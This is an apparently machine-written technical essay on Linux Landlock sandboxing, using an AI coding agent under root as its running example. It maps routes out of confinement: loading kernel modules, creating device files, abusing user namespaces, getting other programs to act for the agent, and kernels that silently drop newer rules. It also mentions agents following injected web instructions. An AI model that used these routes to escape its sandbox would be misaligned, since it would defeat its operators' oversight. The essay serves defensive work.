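# What process-level file sandboxes can and cannot hold once an attacker has administrator rights

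## Processes, administrators and the kernel that checks them

A process-level sandbox is a set of access rules that an operating system attaches to a running program. The rules might list the folders the program may read and those it may write to, and they also apply to any program it starts. Linux has had such a mechanism, Landlock, since 2021, and Apple and Microsoft have their own for macOS and Windows. A program that handles files from strangers may contain a mistake that lets an attacker take it over, and a sandbox is usually meant to limit how much of the machine the attacker can then reach.

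A file sandbox's rules hold only because the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces them. Most people set up a sandbox to stop attackers who have not become administrator or got into the kernel. Once an attacker has done either, how much protection remains depends on the details of how the computer decides who may open a file.

Suppose a developer runs an AI coding agent on a Linux laptop. The agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to build and test it. The developer wants the agent to write only in one project folder, though it may read the compilers and libraries it needs. The developer's letters, saved passwords and keys for logging in to the company's servers are in other folders of the same account.

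Agents like this one have made sandboxes common. They run shell commands, the instructions a developer would otherwise type in a terminal. The model writes these commands as it works, and often nobody reviews them before they run. The commands run under the developer's own account, so the kernel gives them every right the developer has. Ordinary file permissions don't stop a command from deleting the letters or copying the keys, because the developer is allowed to do both.

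The problem is older than AI agents. Mickaël Salaün, who developed Landlock, recalls that multi-user systems began by protecting users from one another, which does nothing against a program that harms the user who started it. His article *Landlock* therefore assumes that any trusted software can become malicious once an attacker has compromised it. An AI agent can do damage even if nobody has broken into the software, because the model may misread an instruction or follow one that somebody planted in a web page.

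Any process can also place itself under Landlock without an administrator's help, whereas older Linux tools for confining programs, such as SELinux and AppArmor, rely on policies that an administrator installs. A company that sells a coding agent can therefore ship the confinement inside the product. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to confine astrophysics programs that accept input from strangers. It also mentions Sandlock, a related tool that Multikernel makes for AI workloads.

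### From a system call to a file

A process is a running program. It has its own memory, and the kernel records which user it runs as and which privileges it holds. To read a file from the disk, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel has full rights over the hardware and either carries out the request or refuses it.

Suppose that one of the agent's commands tries to change a settings file in the developer's home folder, outside the project. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Module Framework*, describe what happens next:

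1. The kernel looks up the path and finds the internal object, called an inode, that stands for the file.
2. It checks for plain errors, such as a file that does not exist.
3. It applies the ordinary permissions. Every file has an owner, a group and a short list of who may read, write or execute it. The developer owns this file and the command runs as the developer, so the request passes.
4. Just before touching the file, the kernel calls the security modules. These are pieces of kernel code that add further access rules, and Landlock is one of them. Landlock finds no rule that permits writing in this folder, and the command gets an error.

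The modules come late in the sequence because a request entering the kernel contains only the text of a path, and another process might change what that path points to between the check and the use. By the time the request reaches the disk level, the path is gone. Wright and colleagues placed their checks in between, where the kernel has identified both the requester and the object requested. In 2001, the US National Security Agency presented SELinux to the kernel developers, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, asked for a general framework instead of one agency's design. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, dates the framework's arrival in the mainstream kernel to December 2003.

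With one exception, a module can only deny requests that the kernel would otherwise allow. If the kernel has already rejected a request, it does not call the module. *LSM Design* (Wright, 2002) explains that this limits the number of checks needed, because the kernel rejects faulty requests at many different points and a module able to overrule every rejection would need a check at each one. The exception is the administrator's special privileges, which a module can grant because they must override ordinary permissions to be useful.

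The kernel checks ordinary file permissions before it checks Landlock's rules. Administrator rights get a process past the first check but do not by themselves get it past the second. If the agent tries to overwrite the system's password file without administrator rights, the ordinary permissions stop it because the file belongs to the administrator, and the request never reaches Landlock. If the same command runs with administrator rights, the ordinary permissions allow it, and the kernel then checks the request against Landlock's rules, as it did with the settings file.

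The kernel mostly makes these checks when a process opens a file. It then gives the process a file descriptor, a reference to the open file, which the process can use to read or write without another permission check each time.

### Rules that follow the process

Landlock applies its rules to processes, even though the rules name folders. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2025), the kernel's account of the design, describes a Landlock domain (the set of rules in force on a process) as attached to the process's credentials, the same record that holds its user and privileges. The restriction on the agent isn't stored in the settings file, so the developer can still edit that file freely while the agent's attempts to change it fail.

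Whether the rules bind a process depends on its ancestry and on when it was started. Salaün's article illustrates this with a family tree of processes, which fits the coding agent well. Suppose the agent starts a helper that indexes the project, then places itself under the sandbox rules, and then opens a shell to run commands. The shell inherits the rules, but the helper does not because it was already running when the agent adopted them. If the shell then adds stricter rules of its own and starts a test program, the shell and the test program must both satisfy the old rules and the new ones.

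According to the kernel's programming guide *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a process under Landlock can add restrictions but never remove one. It is safe to let every program use Landlock because a program can only reduce its own rights and those of the processes it starts later.

A sandbox that restricts only the agent leaves other programs able to do what the agent cannot. The indexing helper, the editor and any background service with sufficient rights can still write anywhere in the developer's account. If the agent can get one of these programs to write a file on its behalf, the kernel allows the write because it comes from a process without sandbox rules. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Landlock closes some of these routes, and its design documents discuss the danger at length, but it exists wherever rules attach to a process rather than to the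 file.

### Root, and the pieces of root

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the administrator account is called root. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, privileged processes traditionally "bypass all kernel permission checks". This is true of ordinary permissions but not of security modules, as the password-file example showed.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate privileges called capabilities, which the kernel can grant or withhold one at a time. The manual lists about forty. Separate ones let a process ignore the read, write and execute permissions on files, inspect and alter the memory of other processes, load new code into the kernel, and open the special files that give access to the machine's raw memory. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many unrelated operations that the manual suggests calling it "the new root".

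The ability to ignore file permissions is only a small part of root's power, and it is the part that a folder-based sandbox addresses most directly. Root also includes capabilities for kernel code and raw memory, which concern the mechanism that enforces the sandbox.

A process can get administrator rights in several ways. The developer may have started the agent as root, perhaps to let it install software. Some programs, such as sudo, run as root no matter who starts them, though the Linux process setting no_new_privs blocks this route. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged program to gain rights that nobody granted, which is called privilege escalation.

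### Other ways to confine a program

Products often combine process-level sandboxes with several other mechanisms. For an attacker with root, the most important difference between these mechanisms is whether the confined program uses the host's kernel or its own.

A namespace gives a group of processes a private view of a system resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for mount points (which determine the files a process sees), network devices and process numbers. The agent could run in a mount namespace that leaves out the developer's other folders, but it would still use the host's kernel.

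User namespaces make the term "root" ambiguous. Any ordinary user can create one, unless the administrator has disabled this, and inside it the user holds every capability. Those capabilities apply only to what belongs to the namespace, so a process there cannot, for instance, load kernel modules or set the machine's clock. It can, however, reach kernel code that ordinary users otherwise cannot, and could exploit a flaw in that code.

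Much server software now runs in containers, which consist largely of namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time. A container can look like a complete machine to the program inside it, but it shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who uses a flaw to take control of that kernel also controls the host. Salaün adds that namespaces create views of kernel resources and were never meant to be an access-control system.

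Seccomp is a filter that limits which system calls a process may make, and child processes inherit it. It checks the call's number and raw argument values but cannot follow a pointer into memory to read a file's path. As Brandt and colleagues point out, a seccomp filter therefore cannot tell a request for the system's password file from a request for the user's scratch folder. It does reduce how much of the host's kernel a process can reach, so an attacker cannot exploit a bug in a system call that the filter blocks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as one component for building sandboxes. Landlock and seccomp therefore complement each other.

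A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with a complete operating system that runs on its own kernel instead of the host's. Brandt and colleagues note that a program inside one could gain administrator rights there without affecting the host. Some products now use a microVM, a small virtual machine that runs a single untrusted job. The separation is less convenient for a coding agent, which has to work on the developer's project. Somebody must copy the project folder into the virtual machine or share it, and the attacker can reach whatever the host shares. Salaün thinks virtual machines make sense where the host shares few resources with the guest, the system inside. A coding agent that needs only one folder comes fairly close to that.

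### Where an attacker can stand

"The attacker has root" can describe three different situations. The first two involve the same administrator rights and differ in whether the sandbox rules still apply to the attacker's process.

Root inside the sandbox means a process that has administrator rights but is still under the sandbox rules. It is either the agent itself, if the developer started it as root, or a command the agent ran that became root through a flaw and kept the rules it inherited. Root outside the sandbox means an administrator process on the same machine that was never placed under the sandbox rules, such as a backup service or the login session of an intruder who got in another way. Control of the kernel means the ability to run code in the kernel or change its memory, where the kernel stores the sandbox rules with its other records about each process.

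| Position | What it can ask for |
|---|---|
| Root inside the sandbox | Anything root may request, but the sandbox rules still apply to whatever they cover |
| Root outside the sandbox | Anything root may request, including files that the agent may not touch |
| Control of the kernel | It need not ask: it can change files, memory and the sandbox rules directly |

The Linux kernel's developers defend the kernel against ordinary users more strictly than against root. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, promises that users without special capabilities cannot alter the kernel's memory or grant themselves new rights, and it treats a bug that breaks this promise as a security breach. It makes no comparable promise about root. Its definition of a vulnerability excludes anything root does in the initial namespace, meaning on the machine itself, so an administrator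 who loads code into the kernel is using a privilege root already has. By default, therefore, little separates root outside the sandbox from control of the kernel, though an administrator can add protection with additional settings.

A process running as root inside the sandbox has the administrator's capabilities, some of which offer a route towards the kernel, but it is also subject to the sandbox's rules. Whether it can reach either of the other positions depends on exactly what those rules cover.

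Each position also refers to one particular kernel. If the developer runs the agent in a virtual machine, an attacker may hold all three positions in the guest, including full control of its kernel, and still have access on the host only to what it shares with the guest, such as the project folder and a network connection.

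## Landlock on Linux: what its file rules stop and what they leave open

Landlock is meant to defend against an attacker who has taken over a program but has no administrator rights. In his 2024 article, Salaün says it aims to protect users from attacks on their applications. He wanted a mechanism that stays fast however many sandboxes are nested, controls access to particular files and network ports, lets developers build the rules into the program, and works for any process, privileged or not. In the kernel guide, he claims only that such a sandbox should help limit the damage from bugs and malicious behaviour.

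Hostile programs can use Landlock too, so a process must choose its restrictions from a fixed list. Several early versions of Landlock let programs supply small pieces of code for the kernel to run during each check. Salaün removed this feature in 2020 because attackers can turn such code against the kernel or use it to spy on other programs.

### Three system calls

The developer's coding agent should adopt its rules when it starts, before it runs any command that the model has written. It makes three system calls:

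1. It creates a ruleset and tells the kernel which kinds of action the ruleset handles. The agent's list includes reading and writing files, listing folders, running programs, and creating and deleting files. The kernel will deny every handled action unless a rule allows it.
2. It adds rules, each of which permits certain actions in one folder and everything below it. One rule lets the agent read and run what is in /usr, where the compilers and libraries are. Another gives it all the handled actions in the project folder.
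3. It asks the kernel to enforce the ruleset. The kernel combines the new rules with any that the agent inherited, and the result becomes the Landlock domain that the agent passes on to its commands. (An unprivileged process must also set no_new_privs.)

If a command now tries to copy the developer's login keys, the kernel returns an error because no rule permits reading in that folder. The company that makes the agent did not need to know where the keys were, because it listed only what the agent needs.

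Landlock restricts only the actions that a program lists in its first call, except for moving files between folders, which it restricts even if unlisted. If the agent's makers had listed writing but forgotten reading, any command could read the keys, even though no rule grants access to them. Salaün's reason for this design is that if the kernel denied unlisted actions, each new kernel could make old sandboxes stricter and break programs that used to work.

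In the second call, the agent passes the kernel an open folder, not the text of a path. The kernel ties the rule to the folder's inode, so the rule still applies if the developer renames the project folder. The kernel keeps this link only in memory. Salaün could not store the rules on the files themselves, as SELinux does with its labels, because many sandboxes may apply different rules to the same file at once, and an ordinary user cannot label files that belong to root or sit on a read-only disk. Rules based on path text would not work either, because two processes in different mount namespaces may see different files under the same path.

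The third call restricts only one thread, a single strand of execution within a process. A process's threads share memory, so an attacker in a restricted thread can tamper with an unrestricted one and act through it. Salaün says threads should not serve as security boundaries. A program should apply its rules while it has only one thread or, on recent kernels, tell Landlock to restrict all its threads at once.

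### How the kernel checks a path

When the agent tries to open a file, Landlock checks for rules on the file and then on each parent folder up to the root of the file system. A rule at any of these levels can grant the request.

Landlock rules can only grant access, so a rule on a subfolder cannot narrow a rule on the folder above it. If the agent may write in the project folder, its makers cannot add a rule that protects one subfolder, such as the one with the version-control settings. They would instead have to grant write access to the other subfolders one by one. Salaün recommends placing rules on small, specific folders anyway, such as a read-only rule on a documents folder rather than on the whole home folder.

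Each time a process enforces another ruleset, the kernel adds a layer to the process's domain. A layer grants a request if at least one of its rules on the path allows it, but every layer must grant the request.

Suppose the agent's shell starts a test program that adopts a second ruleset of its own, handling the same actions. That ruleset allows reading anywhere in the developer's home folder, which contains the project, and allows writing only in the project's build folder. The kernel then decides as follows:

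| The test program asks to | The agent's layer | The test program's layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the build folder | The project rule grants it | The build rule grants it | Allowed |
| Read the source code | The project rule grants it | The home rule grants it | Allowed |
| Write to the source code | The project rule grants it | The home rule grants only reading | Denied |
| Read the saved passwords | No rule on the path grants it | The home rule grants it | Denied |

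The last row matters most for security. The test program gave itself permission to read the whole home folder but gained no extra access, because the agent's layer still applies.

A domain can hold at most 16 layers. Trying to add another fails with an error. The existing layers remain in force, but the new program doesn't get the extra confinement. Salaün therefore recommends that programs that launch other programs, such as shells and container managers, apply their rules once rather than keep adding to them.

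Sandbox layers imposed from outside a program are also more dependable than the one it places on itself. In Salaün's example, the user's login session has one sandbox, a launcher adds a tighter one, and a picture viewer adds a third that allows access only to the chosen picture and a cache folder. A malicious picture might take over the viewer and leave a second attack in the cache. When the viewer next starts and reads its cache, that attack could run before the viewer restricts itself and prevent it from doing so, but the two outer layers would still apply.

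### Moving a file can change its rights

Under Landlock, a process's rights to a file depend on the folder the file is in, so moving the file can change those rights. Suppose the agent may write to files in the project folder but may only read those in a folder of shared templates. A hard link can give a file a second name in another folder without copying it. If the agent could link a template into the project folder, it could edit the original through the new name.

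Landlock therefore has a separate right for moving or linking a file between folders, and the agent needs it for both the old and the new folder. The kernel also compares the file's rights in the two places, layer by layer, and refuses the operation if the file would gain any. The agent must also have the right to create that type of file in the new folder and, for a move, to remove it from the old one. Salaün calls this the most complex part of Landlock. The first version avoided the problem by refusing every move between folders, and the kernel still refuses them under a ruleset that doesn't name the right.

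Most programs handle a refusal well. The kernel usually returns the same error as for a move between two disks, and a program that gets this error normally copies the file and deletes the original. A copied template is harmless because editing the copy does not change the original.

Mounting could cause the same trouble on a larger scale, since it can make a whole folder appear somewhere else. Landlock therefore blocks a process with file rules from mounting anything. It does not block chroot, which makes a process treat some folder as the top of the file system, because chroot only narrows what the process can see.

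### The same file in two places

A bind mount made before the sandbox starts can expose files from outside the project folder. Such a mount makes a folder's files available at a second path, and Landlock can apply rules from either path. If somebody has already mounted the developer's letters inside the project folder, the project rule covers them too, and the agent can edit them there. Brandt and colleagues raise this concern. They also block mount calls with seccomp, although Landlock already denies those calls to any process with file rules.

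OverlayFS, which container software often uses, combines a lower folder, typically a read-only system image, with an upper folder that stores changes. It shows the two as one merged folder. Landlock treats all three as unrelated sets of files. Salaün warns that a rule on the lower or upper folder does not apply to the merged folder, or the other way round. For a carefully written sandbox this is mostly an inconvenience, because Landlock blocks any folder that no rule covers. But a broad rule that lets the agent read a large system folder may also cover the place where the upper folder is stored, and the agent could then read files there that it is not allowed to read in the merged folder.

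Bind mounts also led to a bug in Landlock's path check. If someone moves a folder out of the directory tree that a bind mount shows, a process already using the folder through the mount can keep using it. The folder is then "disconnected", meaning that the walk up from it no longer passes through the top of the mount. Landlock could miss some of the rules that should have applied, and moving or linking a file could leave it with more rights than before. The kernel now considers both routes, from the folder up to the root of its own file system and from the mount point upwards.

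Salaün lists this as erratum 3, one of four fixes that programs can query the kernel for. The documentation for Linux 7.2, also by Salaün, files it under the first version of Landlock, which suggests that the fault was old. An attacker needed an unusual arrangement of mounts to exploit it, but not root. The other three errata are milder: Landlock had blocked some network protocols that only resemble TCP, blocked signals between threads of the same process, and required the wrong access right for a special marker file that OverlayFS uses. Salaün advises almost all programs not to check for errata, because switching off the sandbox on an affected kernel would leave a program worse off than keeping it.

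### What a confined program can still do

Landlock checks read and write access only when a file is opened, so the agent can still use files it opened before it adopted its rules. An unconfined program can also pass it files that are already open. Brandt and colleagues dealt with this in their astrophysics programs by enforcing the rules before the program read any user input. They point out that this works because of where the programmer placed the call that enforces the rules. The kernel does not check the placement.

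The terminal is an open file of this kind, and coding agents commonly run in one. Some Linux systems have let a program control other programs on the same terminal, which could include the developer's unconfined shell. Modern systems reserve this ability for administrators, though part of this restriction is configurable. Landlock can restrict the commands a process sends to a device, but only if the process opens the device after the rules take effect. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing the inherited terminal or reopening it without the right to send such commands.

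Salaün lists several file operations that Landlock does not restrict, including entering a folder, checking whether a file exists, reading its size and dates, locking it, and changing its permissions, owner or timestamps. The agent cannot read the developer's private key, but it can find out that the key exists and how big it is. It can also change the key's permissions so that every other account on the machine can read it, because the developer owns the file and the ordinary permissions allow the change.

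Brandt and colleagues confirmed part of this by experiment. Landlock stopped them from listing a forbidden folder, but they could still learn which names existed in it by guessing. They also report that Landlock stopped them from changing the permissions of sudo, which conflicts with the kernel guide. It seems likelier that the account running the test did not own the file, so ordinary permissions blocked the change. A seccomp filter could block all permission changes, but it cannot block them for one folder only.

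Landlock also has no explicit rules for some file-like objects that aren't stored on disk, such as pipes and sockets that a process reaches through /proc, the folder where Linux presents information about running processes. A separate restriction provides much of the protection here. It stops a confined process from inspecting or altering the memory of a process outside its domain, and it also covers the sensitive entries in /proc. This is why the agent can't simply take over the unconfined indexing helper and use its rights.

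The agent may still be able to get the helper to act on its behalf. Programs on one machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which are connection points for local services. Until recently, Landlock could not restrict connections to sockets that have a path in the file system. It now can, but it controls only whether the agent may connect, not what the service does with a request. Salaün puts display servers, sound servers and similar programs outside Landlock's scope and leaves access control to those programs.

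Landlock's network rules are also coarse. They specify ports, not destinations, so an agent allowed to reach its language model over the HTTPS port can connect to that port on any server. Brandt and colleagues worried about programs that smuggle data out in DNS lookups. When they tested Landlock, it had no rules for UDP, the protocol that normally carries these lookups, and they blocked UDP with seccomp. Newer kernels have UDP rules, but an agent that needs DNS must have the usual port open, and smuggled data can leave through the same port.

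Landlock does not limit resource use, so a confined program can start processes until nothing else can run, unless an administrator sets separate limits. Brandt and colleagues attribute many failures to badly written policies. Their examples include a policy that lets a confined program write to a folder from which other programs load libraries. The same danger applies to any writable file that an unconfined program will later trust.

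Bugs in Landlock have also let programs escape restrictions that their developers had requested, though the two described here did not involve files. *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (Salaün, 2026), a June 2026 pull request asking Linus Torvalds to merge changes into the kernel, included Bryam Vargas's fix for a bug that let confined programs send signals to processes they should not have reached. *Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4* (Salaün, 2026), sent the next month, included Matthieu Buffet's fix for a way around the TCP connection rules. Landlock had failed to check TCP Fast Open, which opens a connection and sends data in a single step.

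This happened in well-tested code. The tests ran 91.7% of Landlock's lines before the July repair. According to Salaün's article, the version in Linux 6.7 had about 2,000 lines of Landlock code and 5,400 lines of tests. But coverage only measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it cannot reveal a missing check.

### What each version added

Salaün released Landlock with a few features and has extended it since. Each extension gets an ABI number, which is the version of the interface between Landlock and the programs that use it.

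| ABI | What it added | What a confined program could do before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reading, writing, running, listing, creating and deleting | Anything its user could do, as far as Landlock was concerned |
| 2 | A right to move and link files between folders | Less than now: Landlock refused all such moves |
| 3 | Truncation (cutting a file short) | Empty a file it had no right to write to |
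| 4 | TCP ports, for accepting and making connections | Use any TCP port |
| 5 | Commands to devices (ioctl) | Send any command to a device it could open |
| 6 | Signals, and Unix sockets without a path | Signal the user's other programs and connect to their sockets |
| 7 | Control over the logging of refusals | No change in confinement |
| 8 | Enforcement on all threads at once | Keep unrestricted threads if it already had several |
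| 9 | Unix sockets with a path | Connect to any local service that accepted its user |
| 10 | UDP ports, and finer control of logging | Use any UDP port |
| 11 | Setting no_new_privs as part of enforcement | No change in confinement |

Landlock's ABI 1 came with Linux 5.13 in 2021, and ABI 4 with Linux 6.7. New ABI versions have since come faster. Salaün submitted the thread feature in February 2026 (*Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*) and ABI 11 in August (*Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*). The kernel guide of October 2026 already describes ABI 12, which adds rules for capabilities and namespaces.

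Landlock ABI 1 and 2 have no access right for truncation, so they never check it. On a kernel with either version, the agent cannot overwrite the developer's letters because it has no right to write there, but it can still truncate each one to zero length if the ordinary file permissions allow it, as they do here.

### Best effort on an old kernel

A company that ships a coding agent doesn't choose its customers' kernels, which may not support every Landlock restriction. Salaün recommends what he calls a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the kernel's Landlock ABI version, drops the restrictions that the kernel doesn't support, and enforces the rest. If Landlock is missing entirely, his sample code prints a message and continues running.

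Libraries do this work for programmers, sometimes without any message. Curiosity's *ABI versions*, the documentation for a library that lets C# programs use Landlock, describes restrictions newer than the running kernel as "silently dropped". Suppose the agent's makers wrote their rules for ABI 10, and the developer's laptop has ABI 2. The agent starts normally and may report that its sandbox is on. The kernel still stops it from reading the keys, but not from emptying the letters, connecting to any server, signalling the developer's other programs or using local services through their sockets.

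Salaün defends this approach by arguing that partial confinement is better than none, and that users on old systems deserve whatever protection their kernel can give. That seems right for a picture viewer, since people would open the pictures anyway. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because a developer may let the agent run commands unreviewed because of the sandbox. If the confinement is weaker than it appears, the developer may take a risk they would otherwise have declined. Curiosity's library also lets a program require a minimum version or refuse to start, and there is good reason to use one of these options for an agent that is presented as confined.

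A kernel's version number isn't enough to show whether Landlock is available. An administrator can build a kernel without Landlock or leave it disabled at startup, and Salaün notes that Linux distributions often replace the default list of security modules. Container software may also block Landlock. Much of this software filters system calls with seccomp, and its makers had to permit Landlock's three calls before programs in containers could use them.

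A program built for an older Landlock ABI does not gain newer restrictions on a newer kernel, because the kernel denies only the actions that the program's ruleset names. For example, an agent built for ABI 3 gets no network restrictions on a kernel that supports ABI 10. For this reason, a Landlock newsletter on Openwall (2024) recommended that developers update their libraries and use the latest ABI.

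In 2024, an attacker who had spent more than two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils project, which makes a widely used compression tool, planted a backdoor in the tool. The attacker also sabotaged a configuration check, which quietly turned off the tool's Landlock support. Salaün takes this as a sign that Landlock hinders attackers. The sabotage also shows that an attacker may not need to break the sandbox if a program will run without it.

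## Landlock when the attacker has root

Suppose the project's tests need a network port that Linux reserves for administrators, so the developer starts the agent as root. The agent then applies its usual Landlock rules to itself, which let it read and run files in /usr and give it full access to the project folder. If the model follows an instruction that somebody planted in a web page, it does so with administrator rights.

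### Root inside the sandbox

Landlock's file rules still hold when the attacker has root, because its checks make no exception for root and root cannot remove the rules. A process keeps its Landlock domain even when it switches to another user account. Salaün explains that the domain ends when the last process in it exits.

Landlock's ban on mounting also applies to root, so the agent cannot make the home folder appear inside the project folder. Landlock also blocks pivot_root, a call that replaces the top of the file tree with another folder. A domain with only network rules lacks this protection, so a root process in one can still mount anything.

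The agent still can't take over the unconfined indexing helper, although root can normally control any process through ptrace, the interface that debuggers use. Landlock lets a confined process trace only processes in its own domain or in one nested inside it, even if it holds the capability to trace any process.

Landlock restricts signals and connections to local services only if the ruleset specifies it, and this matters more once the agent is root. Most Linux machines have a service manager that starts programs at root's request, outside the agent's domain. If the agent can reach the service manager's socket, it may be able to request an unconfined root process. On a kernel with Landlock ABI 9, the agent's makers can deny that connection.

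### Rules written for an ordinary user

A Landlock ruleset that is strict enough for an ordinary user can be too loose for root, because root can bypass the file permissions that also restrict an ordinary user.

Salaün's example of a broad sandbox for a login session allows reading and writing in /proc. This does little harm with an ordinary user, because root owns the kernel settings there. A root process under the same rule could change them. Some of these settings determine which program the kernel starts when a certain event occurs, and the kernel starts it outside the sandbox.

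Device files cause similar trouble. A device file represents a piece of hardware, such as a disk, and can be in any folder. Landlock has separate rights for creating device files, and ordinary users lose nothing without them because the kernel already stops those users from creating such files. But if the agent's makers grant every right in the project folder, a root process can create a device file there for the whole disk, and the project rule then lets it read and write the disk. A ruleset for a root process should leave out the rights to create device files.

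Landlock also doesn't restrict changes to a file's permissions or owner, so a sandboxed agent running as root can change them for any file on the machine. It still can't read the system's file of password hashes, but it could make that file readable to every program outside the sandbox.

### Capabilities that reach the kernel

File rules cover requests to open, create, move or delete files. Several of root's capabilities allow requests that file rules don't cover, and some of those requests can change the kernel. The table lists the most important of these capabilities and the controls that can deny each. "Capability rule" means the new Landlock rule type in ABI 12, and "lockdown" is a kernel mode that restricts root.

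| What the capability allows | Capability | Do Landlock's file restrictions stop it? | What else can deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load code into the kernel as a module | CAP_SYS_MODULE | No | Capability rule, seccomp, lockdown (unless the module has a valid signature) |
| Replace the running kernel with another | CAP_SYS_BOOT | No | Capability rule, seccomp, lockdown (unless the new kernel has a valid signature) |
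| Control hardware directly through I/O ports | CAP_SYS_RAWIO | No | Capability rule, seccomp, lockdown |
| Open the device file for raw memory | CAP_SYS_RAWIO | Yes, unless a rule grants that file | Capability rule, lockdown |
| Run small, pre-checked programs in the kernel (BPF) | CAP_BPF, often with CAP_PERFMON | No | Capability rule, seccomp, lockdown in part |
| Create device files | CAP_MKNOD | Yes, if the ruleset withholds the right | Capability rule, seccomp |
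| Take over other processes | CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Yes, for processes outside the domain | Capability rule, seccomp |
| Mount file systems | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Yes | Capability rule, seccomp |

An agent with CAP_SYS_MODULE (first row) can defeat a sandbox that has only file rules if the kernel accepts unsigned modules. It can load a module that removes the agent's restrictions.

CAP_SYS_RAWIO also lets a process read the kernel's memory through the file /proc/kcore. That memory can contain passwords and keys from the whole machine. Root.cz's *Do jádra Linux míří klíčový ovladač AMDXDNA 1.0* reports that Chris Down of Meta has written an option to block the file. It should arrive in Linux 7.5, and administrators will have to switch it on. Landlock already denies access to the file unless a rule grants it, which is another reason not to grant access to all of /proc.

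The simplest control is to drop every capability except the one for reserved ports before the agent starts. The program that launches the agent can do this and set a limit so that the agent's commands cannot regain the dropped capabilities. This works on any kernel that supports Landlock.

A root process can still write to system files after dropping its capabilities, because it still runs as user ID 0. That user owns the system's files and most of the settings in /proc, and ordinary permissions let an owner write to its own files. Sandboxing a root process therefore requires both adding file rules and dropping its capabilities.

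### What no_new_privs prevents

Most developers do not start their agents as root, so an attacker has to get root's rights another way. One way is to run a program such as sudo, or one with individual capabilities attached to its file. Once a process sets no_new_privs, the kernel starts such programs with the caller's own rights. Child processes inherit the setting, and no process can switch it off.

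Landlock requires any process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN to set no_new_privs, mainly to protect privileged programs. Suppose a program that runs as root checks a list of banned users but, through a programmer's oversight, lets everybody in when it cannot open the list. Without this requirement, an ordinary user could adopt Landlock rules that block access to the list and then start the program. The program, which was not designed to run under somebody else's restrictions, would then let banned users in.

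A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can apply Landlock rules to itself without setting no_new_privs. If a launcher running as root does this and then starts the agent under the developer's account, the agent can run sudo and similar programs with their full rights. These programs remain in the agent's Landlock domain, so an attacker who gains root through them is still restricted by the sandbox. But the programs may behave unpredictably under restrictions they weren't written for, and Salaün warns that they could become confused deputies. He advises setting no_new_privs unless a sandboxed program is expected to gain privileges this way.

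Before Landlock ABI 11, a program had to set no_new_privs in one call and enforce its rules in another. If the second call failed, the program could no longer use sudo, even though its rules were not enforced. With ABI 11, a program can request both in one call, and the kernel sets no_new_privs only if it also enforces the rules.

The setting doesn't affect rights that a process already has. It also doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw or takes over a running root service.

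### User namespaces as a way to more kernel code

An agent under no_new_privs can still create a user namespace and use the capabilities it gets there to reach kernel code that is normally open only to administrators.

Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, describes how attackers have used user namespaces. An unprivileged user creates one to get capabilities, then creates a second namespace in which to use them. With a new network namespace, for example, the user can configure a private firewall. The firewall code runs in the machine's only kernel, so a flaw in it can give the attacker control of the whole machine. Salaün lists flaws from 2022 to 2026, including Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, that attackers could exploit only with capabilities gained this way.

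Advisories for the 2026 flaws recommended that administrators temporarily stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Debian, among others, has a setting for this. But many sandboxes and containers use user namespaces themselves, so the setting protects the kernel but removes the protection they provide.

Older per-program controls don't work well here. Seccomp can block the calls that create namespaces, but one of them, clone3, takes its options in a memory structure that seccomp cannot read, so container software has to block clone3 altogether. Landlock's file rules help somewhat because their ban on mounting also applies inside new namespaces, but they don't restrict access to firewall code.

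### The capability and namespace rules of ABI 12

Landlock's ABI 12 adds capability rules, which list the capabilities a process may use, and namespace rules, which list the types of namespace it may create, join or obtain a reference to. Once a ruleset handles either kind, the kernel denies anything of that kind that the rules do not list, including any capabilities that future kernels add. The process stays in the namespaces it was already in.

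The developer's agent needs only the capability for reserved ports. If its ruleset restricts both capabilities and namespaces, and allows only that capability and no namespaces, the agent can run the tests. It cannot load a module, use an I/O port or create a user namespace, even though it is still running as root.

Salaün recommends restricting both namespaces and capabilities. If the agent's makers restricted only namespaces, an agent running as root could not create a user namespace, but it would not need one, since it could use its existing capabilities on the machine itself. If they restricted only capabilities, the agent could still create user namespaces, because the kernel requires no capability for that. It could then use any capability the rules allowed in the new namespace, perhaps against code that its makers never considered. If the rules allowed CAP_SYS_ADMIN because some tool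 needs it, the agent could also create every other type of namespace.

When both kinds of rule are in force, creating a network namespace requires one rule that permits network namespaces and another that permits CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Either kind alone could have stopped the attacks on Salaün's list if it was strict enough. The second one matters for programs that need an exception.

Landlock's capability rules block the use of a capability without removing it from the process. The kernel may still report that the agent has the full set, and the agent finds out that a capability is denied only when it tries to use it. A monitoring tool that lists each process's capabilities would therefore show the agent as fully privileged. If an attacker removes the Landlock domain, the capabilities it denied become usable again, while any that the launcher dropped are still missing. It therefore makes sense to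 drop the capabilities the agent never needs and to use Landlock's rules for the rest.

Salaün considered simpler designs, such as moving the power to create namespaces out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN into a new capability. He concluded that this would achieve little, because the kernel would have to keep accepting CAP_SYS_ADMIN for existing programs to work. The version he submitted in July 2026 adds about 5,000 lines to the kernel source, more than 3,000 of them in two new test files.

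### Which kernels have these rules

At the end of November 2026, the documentation probably still described capability and namespace rules that no finished kernel included. Salaün's July patches were to become ABI 11, but Linux 7.3 used that number for the no_new_privs option. Salaün's summary of the Landlock changes in that version mentions no capability or namespace rules, and Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2 stops at ABI 10.

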